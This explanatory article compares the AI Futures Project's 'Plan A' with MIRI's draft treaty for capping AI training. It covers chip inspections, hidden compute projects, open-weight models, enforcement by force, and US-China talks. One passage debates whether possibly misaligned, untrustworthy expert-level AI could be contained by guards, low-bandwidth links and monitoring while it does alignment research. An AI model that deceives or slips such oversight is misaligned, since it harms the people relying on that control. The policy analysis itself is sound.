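1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. They move almost all of them to data centres that both countries can audit. The group expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop.
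2. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models up to a shared limit, which both countries raise at the same time.
3. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the limit when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep the models in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment for several years.
4. Around 2040, if the researchers are very confident in the results, they let AI go further.

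Plan A is closer to a licensing system than a ban. It would allow models far better than today's, whereas MIRI's treaty would freeze training at a level that many existing models have already passed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers".

The group has several reasons not to wait longer. Treaties tend to break down, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory train dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't prevent it. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to dangers AI might help reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

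The two plans differ most on whether AI as capable as a top expert can help make superintelligence safe. Plan A depends on that help. Scher and colleagues doubt that such systems would be trustworthy, or that people could get honest work out of untrustworthy ones, and call automating alignment research "an irresponsible gamble". Supporters of Plan A can answer that guards, low-bandwidth connections and constant monitoring would contain these systems even if they were misaligned. Neither side can test its view properly until such systems exist, and MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent them from being built.

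Plan A would slow progress in algorithms but require developers to publish their ideas, and some readers object that this leaves research too free. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that somebody would probably publish a method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's group replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter points out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it. The group includes a longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative and says in the comments that it might be better.

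### Secret projects and downloaded models

Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% could still be dangerous. A country that owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s and hid 1.5% of them would have 150,000 hidden. If it could make them work together, they would reach MIRI's cap in less than two hours and perform about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, which is also above Aguirre's cap.

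Scher and colleagues answer that such a project would be hard to hide. A site with 150,000 H100s would be visible from space, so the country would have to spread the chips over many small sites and keep thousands of builders, technicians and researchers quiet. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But a successful cheat would gain more under MIRI's treaty, because everyone else would stop advancing, whereas Plan A's supervised projects would keep advancing during that time.

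The draft's inspection rules also have a serious weakness. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still rely on spies and informants, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military data centre would be taking an enormous risk, even if the treaty promised protection.

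Open-weight models cause a different problem because people have already downloaded many that were trained above the cap, and no treaty can recall them. The draft therefore tries only to prevent large amounts of further training. That makes sense if the downloaded models are fairly harmless. Scher (2026) suggests that methods available to the open-source community may be only several months behind those of the leading companies. If someone releases a model that can do AI research well, a hidden project could run it on a few unmonitored chips, and any later treaty would have that gap from the start.

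This is the drafters' main argument for acting soon. A government could also restrict the release of the weights of the most capable models without waiting for a treaty, but customers would lose the cheaper and more adaptable products that open-weight models provide.

### Military force and authoritarian misuse

A treaty that permits air strikes could lead to the kind of war it is meant to prevent. Suppose American analysts conclude that a new Chinese data centre is secretly training a banned model. Under the draft, the United States could destroy it on "credible evidence", and China would be expected not to retaliate if the strike was necessary and proportionate. China would probably dispute the evidence, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

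Scher and colleagues reply that force would be a last resort and that countries already act this way, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think clear rules would deter cheating and make misuse less likely than if the threat were left unspoken. That may be right for a weaker country, but it is much less convincing between the two powers on which the treaty depends, since neither has bombed the other's nuclear facilities.

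The agreement's powers over researchers are another danger. Governments could interview scientists, monitor their jobs and computers, and punish them for publishing. A government could silence a critical professor by labeling their work as banned research. Scher (2026) acknowledges that officials could misuse these methods for political repression.

Like supporters of the US bill, the drafters answer that the alternative concentrates power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. Narrow rules, public reporting and shared control between countries would reduce the treaty's own danger. This answer persuades only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

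### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the US nor China appears to have proposed a cap on training or joint inspections of chips, but in September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The dialogue could therefore be about ordinary chatbots, despite its name.

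China's foreign ministry said that month that it wanted to keep talking to the United States, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*, 2026). Trump's speech to the UN in September was much less cooperative.

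The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to check because, although an inspector can count the chips in a data centre, no army will let a rival examine the software in its drones. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons.

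These steps resemble the first ones in MIRI's draft, which would start with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then add advance notice of large training projects, and only after that add caps and inspections. The early steps require little of the two countries and don't commit either to the later ones.

A cap would also require the two governments to agree on who keeps the lead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving its companies time and knowledge to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections would not resolve this disagreement, which is about power rather than cheating. Alexander replies in effect that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it, and that American leaders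 might accept one if they came to fear losing control of AI altogether.

China may have less reason than the United States to insist on building superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than to achieve AGI (Chan (2026)). MIRI's treaty would allow much of that, but it would restrict research into better AI chips, which would leave China dependent on foreign technology or stuck with its own less advanced chips.
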